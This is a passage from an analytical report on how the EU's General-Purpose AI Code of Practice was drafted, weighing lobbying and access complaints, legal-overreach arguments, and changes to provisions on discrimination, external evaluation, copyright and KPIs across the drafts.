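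## The view that model providers had privileged access

Many campaign groups had only one or two people handling the whole subject, so two weeks was a short time for them to answer a long draft. A large technology company could give the work to a team. The AI Office did not create that imbalance, but critics of the drafting argue that the office worsened it by also giving the companies better access.

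Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, made this charge in the most detail in an investigation published on 30 April 2025. They interviewed people involved in the drafting, some of them anonymously, and obtained confidential lobby papers, including ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on and used them to get a weaker Code.

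Both groups exist to oppose corporate influence, and most of the participants they quote come from civil society or represent authors. They quote none of the chairs, and for the AI companies they rely only on lobby papers and public statements. Even so, the Commission's announcements confirm some of the main facts.

### The provider workshops

The investigators complain mainly about the workshops where providers met the chairs. They cite a reported list of invitees on which 15 US companies made up nearly half the total, so the AI Office seems to have invited a little over 30 organisations. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, as well as some European developers, including Mistral AI. It does not show which companies attended or what they said.

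Some 350 other approved organisations, including European companies and small businesses as well as campaigners and academics, had no access to these workshops. The division was therefore between the developers of large models and everyone else, including firms that would buy and build on those models.

The AI Office had promised to send all participants minutes of the workshops, but the investigators' sources said they never arrived. Without the minutes, a campaign group could not tell which measures the providers had criticised, so it could not respond. The Commission had about five sets of workshop minutes on file by early 2026, but this does not show whether participants received them in time to use them.

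Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the journalist Cynthia Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that the same channels had been equally open to everyone (*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

Model providers had a channel that some other participants lacked. As late as March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offered "dedicated workshops" to providers and member states, while workshops for civil society and downstream companies were still only planned. Whether this was favouritism depends on how far one accepts the AI Office's reason for it, that providers were the Code's main addressees.

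Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that took part in the drafting, was less critical than the investigators. He told them that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise" because the AI Office had let civil society take part, which the Act did not require, and had given providers direct access in return.

The timing is harder to defend than the separate workshops. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. She took this to mean that the organisers saw civil society's input "as secondary at best". The warning proved too pessimistic, since the final text did change the definition of systemic risk, which mattered a great deal to these groups. But a small organisation that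 believed the warning had little reason to spend a week drafting a detailed proposal.

### Meetings with hundreds of people

Participants other than the model providers took part through the plenary and the working groups. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers sometimes avoided controversial questions.

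Van der Geest said that the meetings had no chat function and that participants could respond to a speaker only with emojis. The European Commission wrote that participants "can express comments during each of those meetings", or in writing within two weeks. Both accounts may be partly right, because some participants had slots to speak aloud. But participants sometimes had to apply for a slot before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.

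Some filtering is unavoidable when hundreds of people join a call. A vote on questions could even have helped civil society and rightsholders, who outnumbered the model providers. But they had to know who their allies were to use that advantage, and participants had no full list of the individuals taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for one and did not get it. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards "to see if they were like-minded or not". The Commission held such a list in early 2026, though it may have compiled it after her request.

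The timetable also caused problems. The third draft was late, and participants heard nothing from the AI Office until the draft arrived in their inboxes. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about a "rushed procedure". Delays hurt small organisations more, because someone who has set aside a week in February to read a draft may not have another free week in March.

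The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) endorsed the investigation on the day it came out and described creators and civil society as "systematically pushed aside". The statement is not independent confirmation, because the investigators had interviewed two of the council's representatives. News Media Europe's *Statement of concern regarding draft AI code of practice* (2025) is more useful as corroboration, because this association of news publishers had questioned the "quality, independence and fairness" of the consultation a month before the investigation came out.

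Both organisations represent people in a commercial dispute with AI companies over copyright. "Systematically pushed aside" also overstates how rightsholders as a group were treated, since several of them met Peukert, the co-chair for copyright. His list of meetings does not, however, name the European Writers' Council.

### The consultants and their clients

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. The AI Office gave the work to a consortium under a 2022 framework contract. Wavestone, a French consultancy, led the consortium, which also included the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three organisations had ties to model providers.

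| Organisation | Ties the campaign groups found |
|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt the AI assistant Copilot, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business. |
| Intellera | The consultancy Accenture bought it in April 2024. Accenture calls itself a "key partner" of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. |
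| CEPS | Its corporate members include Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can give input on its research priorities. |

Wavestone earns money by helping firms adopt Microsoft's AI, so it has a commercial interest in how the EU regulates that AI. An earlier report said that Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients, which may be true in a narrow sense if the French companies that installed Copilot were the ones paying Wavestone. CEPS's tie is different, since its members pay for access to a think tank and many policy institutes have similar arrangements.

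How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. According to insiders, they managed relations with participants, handled communications and collected questions to prepare for meetings. The investigators' sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments that would feed into the drafting. This could have let them influence the text, because the chairs had little time between drafts and might have relied on the summaries. Neither the investigators nor their sources gave an example of a slanted summary.

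EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the work impartially, and the Commission had asked bidders for this contract to declare any conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland who co-wrote a report on conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the campaign groups that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He said that having ties to technology firms "does not necessarily and automatically mean they have a conflict of interest". But he thought the arrangement, even if legal, might be a political and democratic problem.

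Demmke asked whether the consortium had told the Commission about its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for itself. Nobody involved has answered publicly. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and did not respond to questions about conflicts of interest. Intellera and CEPS did not reply to the investigators. The Commission did not reply before publication, and its later reply to Kroet dealt with access to the drafting.

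The two groups then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in early June 2025. They said that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Kroet reports that they argued in their complaint that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should have rejected both firms. She reports no similar allegation against CEPS.

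The complaint relied in part on a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned. This was probably the BlackRock case, which Keating describes in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not properly considered conflicts of interest before hiring the investment company for a study on banking regulation. The comparison only partly supports the campaign groups, because BlackRock was hired to produce the study itself, whereas the consultants supported the chairs, who wrote the Code.

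As of early December 2026, the Ombudsman does not appear to have announced an inquiry into the complaint or published a decision on it, so the allegation against the consultants remains untested. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three open inquiries on AI in the EU administration that Anjinho described in spring 2026. None concerned the consultants. One concerned the Code, but it was about data on energy consumption, and she closed it in October, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

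### The threat not to sign

Providers could also put pressure on the chairs and the Commission outside the workshops, because the Code would be worth little if they refused to sign it. In early 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. The representative therefore expected the drafters to give the companies enough to get them to sign, though not everything they wanted.

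Other participants saw the same pressure. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), a letter to Virkkunen, 16 organisations and individuals praised the chairs' efforts but feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". The signatories included the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT), ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the European Writers' Council. They saw the chairs' position from outside, and the chairs' duty of confidentiality limits what the chairs can say about it.

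The companies also had the support of the US government, while a consumer group had no comparable way to put pressure on the Commission, even if it followed every working group meeting. The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code, which the Commission confirmed receiving. President Trump had already threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on US technology companies. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden".

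Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued that the Commission did not need to give in. Nemitz was a director and later a principal adviser at the Commission until he retired in 2025. Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that took part in the drafting and signed the letter to Virkkunen. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it. This gave companies a reason to withhold their signatures while the text could still be changed.

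Nemitz and Oueslati argued mainly that the AI Act binds every provider in the European market, whether or not it signs the Code, and that staying out means more work for the company. If the companies refused to sign, the Commission could still adopt the Code, possibly in a stricter version, or write its own rules. They also recalled that Google once said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from its search results, and now handles hundreds of thousands a year.

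The argument is legally sound, since the Act still gave the Commission both options in June 2025. In practice, though, the duties would begin about a month after the article appeared, and the Commission would have had to impose rules over the objections of both the companies and the US government. Nemitz and Oueslati's prediction that American judges would punish companies for not signing is more speculative. They cited no case in which a court had treated refusal to join a voluntary foreign code as negligence.

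*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, describes the Code as shaped "to a significant extent by industry participation" and cites Nemitz and Oueslati when discussing it. The citation shows that their view has spread but adds no new evidence for it.

Meta did refuse to sign in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and requirements stricter than the Act's, while OpenAI said it would sign (The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). The chairs had not given Meta enough to win its signature, but the threats may still have had an effect, because the other large companies may have signed only after winning changes. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, told Andrews that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not following the Code.

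The investigators' evidence that the companies succeeded is that the third draft contained changes the companies had asked for. For example, it made the assessment of large-scale illegal discrimination optional and softened several copyright measures. This suggests that the companies influenced the draft, but it does not show whether their access, threats or arguments led to the changes.

### Leaving or staying

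Civil society organisations could also refuse to cooperate. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting on 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft came out. It cited the lack of safeguards for the right to information and what Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* calls the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process".

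Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, such as deepfakes and mass disinformation. "We have not been heard," he added, and refused to let the organisation play the "useful idiots" (De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). In other words, he feared that the organisation's presence would make the Code look more legitimate than it was.

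Groups that stayed had the same worry. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum protections might fall even lower if they left. ARTICLE 19 and the European Writers' Council were among the groups that publicly criticised the process and kept commenting on the text.

An advocacy group's threat to leave the drafting was much weaker than a model provider's threat to refuse to sign. The drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders left, and the AI Office could still cite hundreds of other participants. If Google and OpenAI had refused to sign, the Code would have covered few of the models it was mainly written for. This imbalance arose because signing the Code was voluntary, so better-run meetings would not have removed it.

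### Who saw the final text

The critics' last complaint concerns the three months after written comments closed on 30 March. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". They did not name the companies. The members of the European Parliament who protested in July had heard that most providers received the full final draft, which would be a larger group. The two accounts may describe different moments, or people may have been repeating rumours. In both accounts, some companies saw the text before other participants did, but neither includes a document or a named witness as evidence.

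It is clearer what other participants received. On 3 July, a week before publication, the Commission presented the main changes at a closing online plenary, including the removal of provisions on public transparency, which it said had no legal basis in the Act. In an open letter the next day, the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), participants including Pour Demain, SaferAI and The Future Society asked the Commission to restore the wording of the second or third draft.

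Members of Parliament from several parties objected on similar grounds. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) quotes their complaint about a "last-minute removal".

The signatories of the open letter wanted the public to be able to read the Frameworks and Model Reports, at least on request. They argued that this would place little extra burden on companies, which had to write the documents for the AI Office anyway. After nine months of work on the shared rules, they had one week to defend the provisions that would have helped outsiders check how a company applied those rules to a particular model.

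## The view that the drafting overreached and lacked rules

The Commission said it had dropped those provisions on public transparency because the Act gave no legal basis for them. Other critics thought that much more of the Code lacked a legal basis, and that the drafters had asked companies for things lawmakers had never agreed to.

### Whether the Code works like law

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, made the legal case against the third draft in April 2025, in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). His argument has four steps:

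1. The Court of Justice of the EU treats harmonised standards as "part of EU law", so the bodies that write them must respect the rule of law.
2. The Commission would approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure for putting a law into practice. Following the Code would then have much the same legal effect as following a standard.
3. The rule of law therefore applies to the Code too. The drafters needed proper procedures, and they could only clarify duties that were already in the Act.
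4. They had no such procedures, and they added duties.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the implementing act. Ebers wrote that the Code would take effect only if the Commission approved it through such an act. But approval was optional, since the Commission "may" approve the Code, as Gustavo Gil Gasiola put it in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 (CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*). Signatories have relied on the Code since then without an implementing act. Lawmakers abolished the approval power in July 2026, apparently before the Commission had ever used it.

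Ebers also assumed that following the Code would bring a presumption of conformity, which the Act gives only to standards. This weakens his comparison, because the Court's view of standards rests largely on such legal effects.

His second argument has held up better. He wrote that companies could ignore the Code in theory, but that in practice it would shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act. The Commission now checks signatories against the Code first, and it suggests that other companies compare their own measures with it.

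Ebers wanted the Commission and the AI Board to examine the draft critically before approving it. He expected the approval to take the form of an implementing act, which EU courts can annul. The opinion gives companies less protection because courts normally cannot annul it.

### Procedure, numbers and expertise

The standards bodies work under a detailed regulation from 2012, but Ebers saw "no structured rules, no transparency, and no democratic safeguards" for the Code. By his account, the AI Office first planned to write it in private, then responded to criticism by going to the opposite extreme and inviting nearly 1,000 stakeholders.

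Anyone could read all three drafts, so "no transparency" is too strong. The AI Office also had some rules, such as the ban on chairs with a financial stake. But it made those rules itself, and Article 56 gave participants no way to contest how the chairs had treated their comments.

A detailed regulation doesn't guarantee openness either. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to get more transparency from the standards bodies (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

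Ebers is more convincing when he argues that the number of participants and the shortage of time left little room for careful deliberation. Campaigners who wanted a stricter Code also complained about the crowded meetings and short deadlines. According to Euronews, a Commission official said the May deadline was missed because of requests for longer consultations.

He also objected that academics led the work, many of them without legal training or experience of writing standards, though he did not doubt their technical expertise. The criticism fits some of the chairs, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but not Alexander Peukert, a professor of copyright law. Commission officials also reviewed every draft, so the text did not depend on the chairs' legal knowledge alone. Ebers said standards experts had no meaningful part in the process, but he gave no figures.

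### Parliament and the member states

According to Ebers, the European Parliament had no input into the drafting and the member states had no oversight of it. But the chairs had listed meetings with both among the "key features" of the process a month before his article appeared, in their statement for the European Commission on the third draft. Partnership on AI also includes member state representatives among the people who helped develop the Code.

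Ebers was wrong that Parliament had no input. His argument about oversight is stronger, because the chairs did not have to follow advice from members of Parliament or national officials. The member states got a formal say at the end, when the AI Board assessed the finished Code, but Parliament did not.

Some of its members had tried to influence the text. In March 2025 seven of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen about the third draft, objecting that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers feared the EU was weakening the rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration.

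These lawmakers wanted a more demanding Code, while Ebers wanted a less demanding one. Giving Parliament real control over the drafting would have answered his complaint about democratic safeguards, but it might have produced more of the duties he objected to.

### Duties that are not in the Act

Ebers gave three examples of duties that he thought the drafters had added.

Ebers's main example was outside evaluation. Under the third draft, companies had to obtain external assessments of systemic risk before placing a model on the market. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models and carry out adversarial testing, but does not require outsiders to do this. Ebers is right about the article, but Recital 114, which he also cites, is less clear-cut because it mentions independent external testing as an option where appropriate.

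The other two examples concern copyright. Under the third draft, developers were to make reasonable efforts to find out whether content they obtained from others had been collected by a crawler that follows robots.txt, a file listing what automated programs may copy from a website. They were also to reduce the risk that products built on their models would repeatedly produce infringing material. Ebers argued that neither the Act nor the EU's copyright directive contains these duties. But the Act does require a policy for complying with copyright law, and a company can hardly respect website owners' wishes if it never checks where its data came from.

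The dispute is about how much detail drafters can add to a broad duty before they create a new one. The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" could cover almost any sensible precaution, so a measure's absence from the Act does not prove that the drafters overreached. A code that could only repeat the Act would add nothing useful. But if every sensible precaution counted as a clarification, the chairs could have added any measure they thought wise.

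The law firm Paul Weiss quotes an official assurance that the Code guides companies "without creating new" obligations. This states the aim but doesn't show that each measure avoids creating them.

If Ebers is right about outside evaluation, campaigners could not properly have secured it through the Code and would have had to persuade lawmakers to amend the Act.

### What Google and Meta objected to

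The companies made some of the same legal points, but they were also defending commercial interests. Google's position is the best documented. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers.

Google was right that providers were outnumbered, but this put them at little disadvantage, because participants did not vote on the text and providers could speak to the chairs directly.

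Google also lobbied national governments. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), its entry in the German lobby register, lists six papers on the Code, totalling 130 pages. The company sent them to three ministries and to members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. The longest, at 102 pages, went to the economy ministry on 15 January 2025, the last day for comments on the second draft.

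One of the six is the unsigned *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which Google sent to the finance ministry on 17 February. In it, the company argued that the second draft went far beyond the Act and revived ideas that lawmakers had "debated and rejected". It made several specific objections:

- Mandatory risk assessments by third parties could expose trade secrets and cause bottlenecks.
- Detailed disclosure of a model's size, computing infrastructure and energy use would create security risks. Google preferred broad bands to exact figures.
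- Publishing reports every six months would take essential staff away from their main work.
- Copyright checks on datasets were unclear and would create a large liability risk.

On the same day, Google sent members of the German parliament a one-page version in German, *AI Act Code of Practice*. Google told the finance ministry that "members of civil society" led the working groups, which suggests that campaigners were in charge. It told members of parliament that academic experts led them, which is closer to the truth.

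In the papers, Google names the measures it disliked, so readers can compare its claims with the Act. The company had a reasonable case that the Act does not expressly require third-party assessments. Its objection on energy was weaker because the Act itself requires providers to document energy use, though Google could argue about the level of detail.

Google signed the Code in July 2025. It wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, still objected to "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets (Euronews). A company can therefore sign the Code without accepting every measure as lawful.

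Meta took a harder line, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" in February 2025. When Meta refused to sign the final version that July, it again spoke of "overreach" and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Iyer (2025), in *Google says it will sign EU’s AI code of practice*). The last remark is a criticism of European policy as a whole, and a company can dislike the Act even if the Code does not go beyond it.

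xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" but acknowledged that part of the Act and the Code "promotes AI safety" (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). The companies therefore did not all reject the same things.

European businesses complained too, though more about cost than about legality. In *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the German industry federation BDI warned of "highly demanding and costly" reporting, especially for industrial users of AI. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging" but said its reporting requirements were still too heavy (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*).

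The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the final Code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the law, but still wanted changes to the vague testing duties. If Bitkom is right, the charge of overreach applies more to the drafts than to the final Code.

### The US government's letter

The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments in spring 2025 to say that the Code should not be adopted in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025).

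The letter is not public. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, cites an anonymous source who said the US government called the Code excessively burdensome and also raised concerns about the Act at large. The US objection was therefore only partly that the drafters had exceeded the law. The government also offered EU officials access to its technology experts.

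The letter adds little independent support for the companies' case, because the US government had probably heard their objections before writing it. In February, Kaplan said that the US administration was ready to defend American technology companies and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience". His remarks don't prove that Meta prompted the letter.

The Commission said it would not back down on the Code (Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*).

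### The complaint that the Code asks for too little

Others complain that the Code requires too little on energy use. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains. The Code exempts them in some cases where they lack the data.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called this a loophole that violates the Act. He urged the Commission to fix it when assessing whether the Code was adequate (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). Three days later the Commission declared the Code adequate.

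His legal point is strong. The annex already lets a provider that doesn't know its energy use base the figure on the computing resources used. A company that rents computing power may never see an electricity bill, but it should know roughly how much computing it paid for.

Lagodinsky took the matter to the European Ombudsman in October 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

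By then the Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it to match the Act. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain that position and to address the energy exemption. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, which Lagodinsky had suggested as a way to apply the Code uniformly across the EU (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

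Once the chairs had finished the code, the Commission said it could only accept or reject the whole text. This is a problem for both Ebers, who wanted measures removed, and Lagodinsky, who wanted a measure tightened, because both needed the Commission to check individual measures against the Act. The Commission had done so during the drafting, when it found that the provisions on public transparency lacked a legal basis.

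The July 2026 amendment made the question about an implementing act moot. The European Ombudsman announced on 8 October 2026 that she had closed the case, and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data. She cannot change the Code or order the Commission to change it. The Commission has consulted on how to measure AI's energy use, as part of a study that could lead to an energy and emissions label.

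## What changed from draft to draft, and whose requests prevailed

Ebers thought the drafters had asked too much of companies, while Corporate Europe Observatory thought companies had persuaded them to ask too little. Both criticisms are about the Code's text, so anyone can test them by comparing the three public drafts with the final version.

Five provisions are the most useful for tracing what changed between drafts and whose requests prevailed, because each either drew heavy lobbying or affects what outsiders can learn about a model. They cover discrimination, outside evaluation, copyright checks on datasets, performance indicators and publication.

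### Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs listed six types of risk that every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to treat as systemic. One was "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". A model could cause this if, for example, thousands of employers used it to screen job applicants and it marked down women. Providers "may identify further systemic risks", such as mass surveillance, but would not have to.

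The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) kept discrimination on the required list, though the chairs excluded lawful speech and deliberate misuse. They put privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent on a second list, which companies would "commit to considering" when they looked for further systemic risks.

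The first draft already separated required risks from others, though Corporate Europe Observatory describes this two-level list as new in the second draft. The second draft was slightly stricter on privacy and abuse images, because its "commit to considering" is firmer than the first draft's "may identify".

The investigators found that Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers to member states to ask for discrimination to be taken off the required list. They concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions in detail. The companies may instead have copied the same trade association's draft, but they are unlikely to have arrived at the same words independently.

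The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, gave them what they wanted by now listing discrimination among "other types of risk for potential consideration". A company had to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 objected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

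The chairs also had a legal reason to make this change. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But in the second draft, the chairs had attributed discrimination to "model propensities", which are tendencies rather than abilities, and a weak model can be just as biased as a strong one. The AI Office also noted in the second draft that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead, because companies that don't sign the Code must apply the same definition.

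Campaigners disputed this reading of the law. CDT's brief *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (18 March 2025) points to Recital 110 of the Act, which gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. The Code's first draft had borrowed the recital's phrase about "individuals, communities or societies" almost word for word. A recital cannot override the Act's definition, so each side had a reasonable argument.

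The joint letter to Virkkunen that CDT and 15 others signed goes further and answers three arguments for the change:

- **Ease of compliance.** The chairs had explained that they were building on safety frameworks "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material.
- **Where the risk arises.** Some thought that companies building products on a model were better placed to deal with discrimination. The signatories replied that the Act makes model providers assess systemic risks even if other companies have duties of their own.
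- **The definition.** The signatories argued that a model can also fall under the rules because of its impact, not only its capabilities. They cited the lawmakers' March letter to Virkkunen, whose senders also included the Spanish presidency, which had led the talks for the member states.

The final safety and security chapter is a compromise. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but companies must also follow "a structured process to identify the systemic risks" of their model, which covers risks to fundamental rights. The examples include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material.

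Google and Microsoft kept discrimination off the main list of risks, but campaigners and lawmakers won back a requirement that companies check for it. After checking, a company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

Industry also failed to get the main list of risks shortened further. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German lobby register, proposed making the assessment of harmful manipulation optional too. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model, and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques. The chairs kept harmful manipulation on the main list.

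### Outside evaluation before release

The first draft required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office or a third party. The chairs had not settled what "sufficient" meant, and asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

The second draft limited the requirement for outside assessors to companies that could not show that their model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or that lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves. A company that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could do the assessment internally and explain why.

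The chairs described this as a compromise. Some respondents had asked for stricter rules, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers worried that there were too few qualified assessors and that the measure would become a system of prior approval.

The third draft made outside assessment the general rule, requiring companies to obtain it "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". WITNESS complained that this draft retreated from outside evaluation as the default. That doesn't fit the wording of the commitment, though a broad reading of "sufficiently safe" could have had that effect. CDT and the other signatories of the joint letter pointed out that evaluators would examine only the risks a company had identified, so a shorter list of required risks would also narrow the evaluations.

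The unsigned industry paper on the third draft asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional. It argued that Recital 114 leaves this choice to companies and that the science of evaluation was still immature. Under its proposal, the Code would encourage outside assessment only if a model posed additional risks and the company lacked expertise but could find a qualified assessor.

That request failed. Appendix 3.5 of the final Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. It exempts models that are "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply, and companies that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. Both exemptions resemble conditions in the second draft, so the providers' earlier objections still influenced the final text.

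### Copyright checks on other people's datasets

AI developers often train models on text or image datasets compiled by others. The first draft required them to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for such a dataset.

The second draft was more demanding. A company had to seek assurances from the supplier that the dataset complied with copyright law, and assess whether they were plausible. If it could not get sufficient assurances, as would often happen with a public dataset, it had to study the dataset's description and test random samples, but it did not have to check every work.

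Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, another unsigned paper in the German lobby register, makes nearly the same argument. It asks the chairs to remove the measure on datasets and another requiring lawful access to protected content.

Copyright seems to have mattered more to the companies than outside evaluation. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted evaluation too, but this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

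In the third draft, companies had only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawler that collected the data had followed robots.txt. The second draft had already asked only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts", although the investigators present the change as a retreat from due diligence to reasonable efforts. The third draft also dropped the duty to question a supplier's assurances and to test samples, which was a bigger loss.

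The investigators also say that a ban on infringing uses became a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output. The second draft treated these separately. Companies were to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and make "best efforts" to stop a model from reproducing protected works. The change on output was therefore from "best" to "reasonable" efforts, a smaller concession than the investigators suggest.

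The final copyright chapter has no measure on datasets obtained from others. It keeps a rule on lawful access, but only for content that companies collect from the web themselves. The industry therefore got one of its two requested deletions in full. Of the five provisions, this is the closest match between a specific written request and the final text.

The chairs may also have found the legal argument convincing, since Ebers, who was not writing for a company, made a similar one. The deletion did not change copyright law. According to cop-reader.pages.dev, the online copy of the Code that vice-chair Alexander Zacherl maintains, following the Code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". A publisher can still sue over a dataset, but signatories have not promised the AI Office that they will check that dataset.

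### Key performance indicators

The chairs planned to include key performance indicators (KPIs) from the start but had no time to write them for the first draft.

The second draft had dozens of key performance indicators (KPIs), which the chairs called preliminary. Some set specific requirements that outsiders could have checked. For example, after a model's release, independent assessors were to get access within 30 days of a formal request, and could publish their findings after a 60-day notice period. Other KPIs mostly measured paperwork. One was the percentage of commitments for which a company had written down its procedures, with a target of 100%, which a company could have reached even if those procedures were poor.

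The third draft had no KPIs, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final Code, which has none.

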